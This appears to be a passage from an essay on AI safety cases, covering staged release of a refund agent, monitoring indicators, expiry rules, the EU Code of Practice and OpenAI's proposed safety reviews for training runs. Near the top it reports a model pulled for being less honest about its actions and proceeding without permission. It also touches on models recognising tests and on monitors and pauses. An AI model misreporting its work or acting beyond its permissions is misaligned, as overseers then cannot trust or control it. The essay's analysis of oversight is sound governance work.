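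Stages are useful only if a developer is willing to stop between them. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explains that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking for permission.

The retailer could let the agent serve real customers while staff approve every refund before any money moves. It then has to decide when to stop requiring staff approval. If managers check every day and end the trial as soon as the results look good, each check gives them another chance to be misled by luck, and the usual 95% confidence interval will contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

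*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a certificate that stays valid however often someone checks it. A simple version for the refund agent keeps a running score that starts at 1. Every correct session multiplies the score by 0.998/0.995, or about 1.003, and every wrong refund multiplies it by 0.002/0.005, or 0.4. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for an agent that fails 2 times in 1,000, divided by the probability for an agent that fails 5 times in 1,000.

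If the agent's failure rate is at or above 5 per 1,000, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Managers can therefore check the score daily and remove the staff once it reaches 20. With no wrong refunds, this takes about 1,000 sessions. The 3/n rule takes about 600, but managers must fix that number in advance. Each wrong refund adds about 305 sessions. The method does not assume that sessions are independent, but it does assume that staff notice wrong refunds, and staff who come to trust the agent may approve its refunds out of habit.

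The retailer also needs a rule for stopping early, such as halting the trial if staff find six wrong refunds in the first 300 sessions. An agent that fails 5 times in 1,000 sessions on average would trigger this rule about 0.4% of the time, while one that fails 20 times in 1,000 would trigger it more than half the time.

OpenAI has a stopping rule of this kind for training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors raise a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it could leave a model acting for up to an hour. The monitoring adds an estimated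 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Restarting can take much longer than stopping. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to environments that met its new security standard.

A staged release won't reveal failures too rare or too slow to appear during the trial, and the first customers may differ from later ones.

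### Indicators and expiry

After release, a developer can monitor whether the assumptions in its safety case hold, as well as tracking failures. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to tie measured indicators to claims in their safety case. If a carmaker claims that its car detects pedestrians at 50 metres in daylight, it can track how often the car detects them later than that. Too many late detections disprove the claim, even if the car has never hit anyone.

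Monitoring an assumption often gives a much earlier warning than counting failures. Suppose photographs rise from 1% to 6.6% of sessions, which would raise the refund agent's failure rate to the limit. In 1,000 sessions, the number with photographs would rise from about 10 to about 66, and a computer could count them the same day. Wrong refunds would rise only from about 2 to 5, and staff would have to check all 1,000 sessions to find them. Even if the failure rate hadn't changed, five or more wrong refunds would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

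Indicators that need human judgement, such as the grader's error rate, cost more to measure. The retailer also can't attach an indicator to an assumption that no one has noticed, so it still has to count complaints and audit some sessions at random.

An indicator detects unplanned changes. When the developer or retailer plans a change, such as a new model or tool, it already knows that the existing evidence describes a different system. A safety case should therefore list the changes that void it. The driving example showed that calling a change an update is a weak reason to keep an old case in force.

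The retailer can record which assumptions depend on which part of the configuration, because voiding the whole safety case after every edit would be impractical for a product that changes weekly. A faster payment system affects the assumption about timeouts but not the one about photographs, so only the first needs new tests. A new language model affects nearly every assumption, so nearly all of them need new tests.

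A safety case should also have an end date, since a change may go unnoticed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

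### The refund agent's safety case, rewritten

The retailer's original claim was about "ordinary use" and set no other limits. Its new claim might read as follows:

*Version 4 of the agent, with its current instructions, tools and refund cap, issues a wrong refund in fewer than 5 of 1,000 sessions with the online shop's UK customers, as long as photographs appear in at most 3% of sessions and at most half of the other sessions are long.*

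The evidence is the 10,000 stratified tests, drawn at random from past customer sessions of each kind, and a live trial. Staff confirmed all 116 failures that the grader flagged in the tests. In the trial, staff approved every refund for 2,600 sessions and found 5 wrong ones, which is enough for the running score to pass 20.

| assumption | reason to believe it | indicator after release | response if it fails |
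|---|---|---|---|
| photographs appear in at most 3% of sessions | 1% in last quarter's records | weekly share | send photograph sessions to staff |
| at most half of the other sessions are long | 40% in last quarter's records | weekly share | recalculate the rate; restore staff approval if it could exceed 5 |
| the grader catches at least 90% of wrong refunds | it caught 190 of 200 planted ones; staff found one miss in 300 photograph sessions it had passed | staff reread 300 such sessions each month | correct the estimate; restore staff approval |
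| the agent fails as often in service as in tests of the same kind | tests reuse real sessions; the trial gave a similar overall rate | monthly audit of each kind of session | restore staff approval and retest |
| no refund exceeds the price of the order | engineers read and tested the code | alarm in the payment system | stop the agent at once |
| a timeout does not lead to a second payment | tests included forced timeouts | daily search for duplicate payments | block automatic retries |

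The safety case expires after six months, or sooner if the retailer changes the language model, gives the agent new powers, rewrites the refund policy or opens the service to customers in another country.

These limits leave less room than the estimate of 2.3 suggests. If photographs rise to 3% and long sessions to half of the rest, the expected rate is about 3.4 per 1,000, and the upper end of its margin is about 4.4. That upper end rises to 4.9 if the grader misses 10% of wrong refunds, and to 6.3 if it misses 30%, in which case the tests no longer support the claim at its outer limits. The assumption about the grader therefore deserves more of a reviewer's time than the number of tests does. The live trial doesn't depend on the grader, but it covers only the customers who came during those weeks.

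The new case takes more staff time than the old one, because staff have to approve 2,600 sessions and reread 300 a month. The retailer also can't adopt a better model the day it comes out. For a small shop, it may be cheaper to have staff approve every refund permanently.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice applies similar ideas to general-purpose AI models. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but they can also show compliance in other ways. Its safety chapter is for models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

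artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the main duties. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if the circumstances that justified accepting the risk will foreseeably stop holding, or if the way people use the model or build it into other systems changes substantially. That is close to an expiry rule based on assumptions. Signatories must also leave safety margins, to allow for abilities that emerge after testing, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for people getting around safeguards.

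Monitoring continues after release through methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, logging that protects privacy, and tracking breaches of the usage rules. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless equally safe models are available.

The Code also requires model evaluations to have external validity. Paskov and colleagues proposed such a standard in 2024, when they found that no standards existed for these evaluations. A developer must therefore consider whether its results hold outside the test, but the requirement can't specify how much evidence would be enough for a particular model.

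Developers also have a good deal of discretion elsewhere. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, decide when to run lighter evaluations during development, and justify the size of their safety margins. They may estimate risk in words instead of numbers. Two companies could therefore follow the Code carefully and reach opposite decisions about similar models. The EU's AI Office receives the complete framework in which a company sets out these choices, so it can challenge them. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

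The Code mainly binds the company that makes the model. If the retailer builds its refund agent on another company's model, that company might never learn that customers have started sending photographs, so the retailer has to monitor for this itself.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Both the refund agent's case and the EU assessment concern release decisions, but the 2026 incidents in test environments showed that a model can do damage before release. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

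卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the review would work:

1. The team running the training writes the safety argument, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
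3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

The last step is an expiry condition. In the dissenting report, someone outside the team that wrote the argument looks for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. The leader responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can later establish what happened.

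The proposal leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to OpenAI's leaders. The company also decides which runs count as frontier runs, how quickly staff must answer an alert, and how often a model may recognise tests before training has to stop. Each reviewer's veto is a safeguard, but all the reviewers work for a company that loses money when training stops. By November, OpenAI said its internal advisory group "may" review decisions to advance a model, which is weaker than saying it must.

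thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors that month to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for EU and California rules, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

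InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later suggested a wider version of the idea, in which companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another proxy, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable in use without passing an agreed level. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

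Governments have not filled that gap. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help the industry develop good practice and is not seeking to impose requirements.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that it would be a mistake to rely on safety cases to decide when AI development should slow down. A case about deployment doesn't cover the risk of someone stealing the model or the methods used to build it. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Companies and auditors under pressure to continue would then settle disputed questions by judgement and approve dangerous models.

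His point about theft supports covering more than deployment, and OpenAI's training guidelines do at least include containment. The objection about judgement is harder to answer. The retailer can count photographs, duplicate payments and the grader's misses, but a developer has nothing comparable to count to check the assumption that a model has no hidden goals. Westover would prefer simpler limits for now, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after they made it. That would be easier to check than a safety case, but it would delay the use of safe models as well as dangerous ones.
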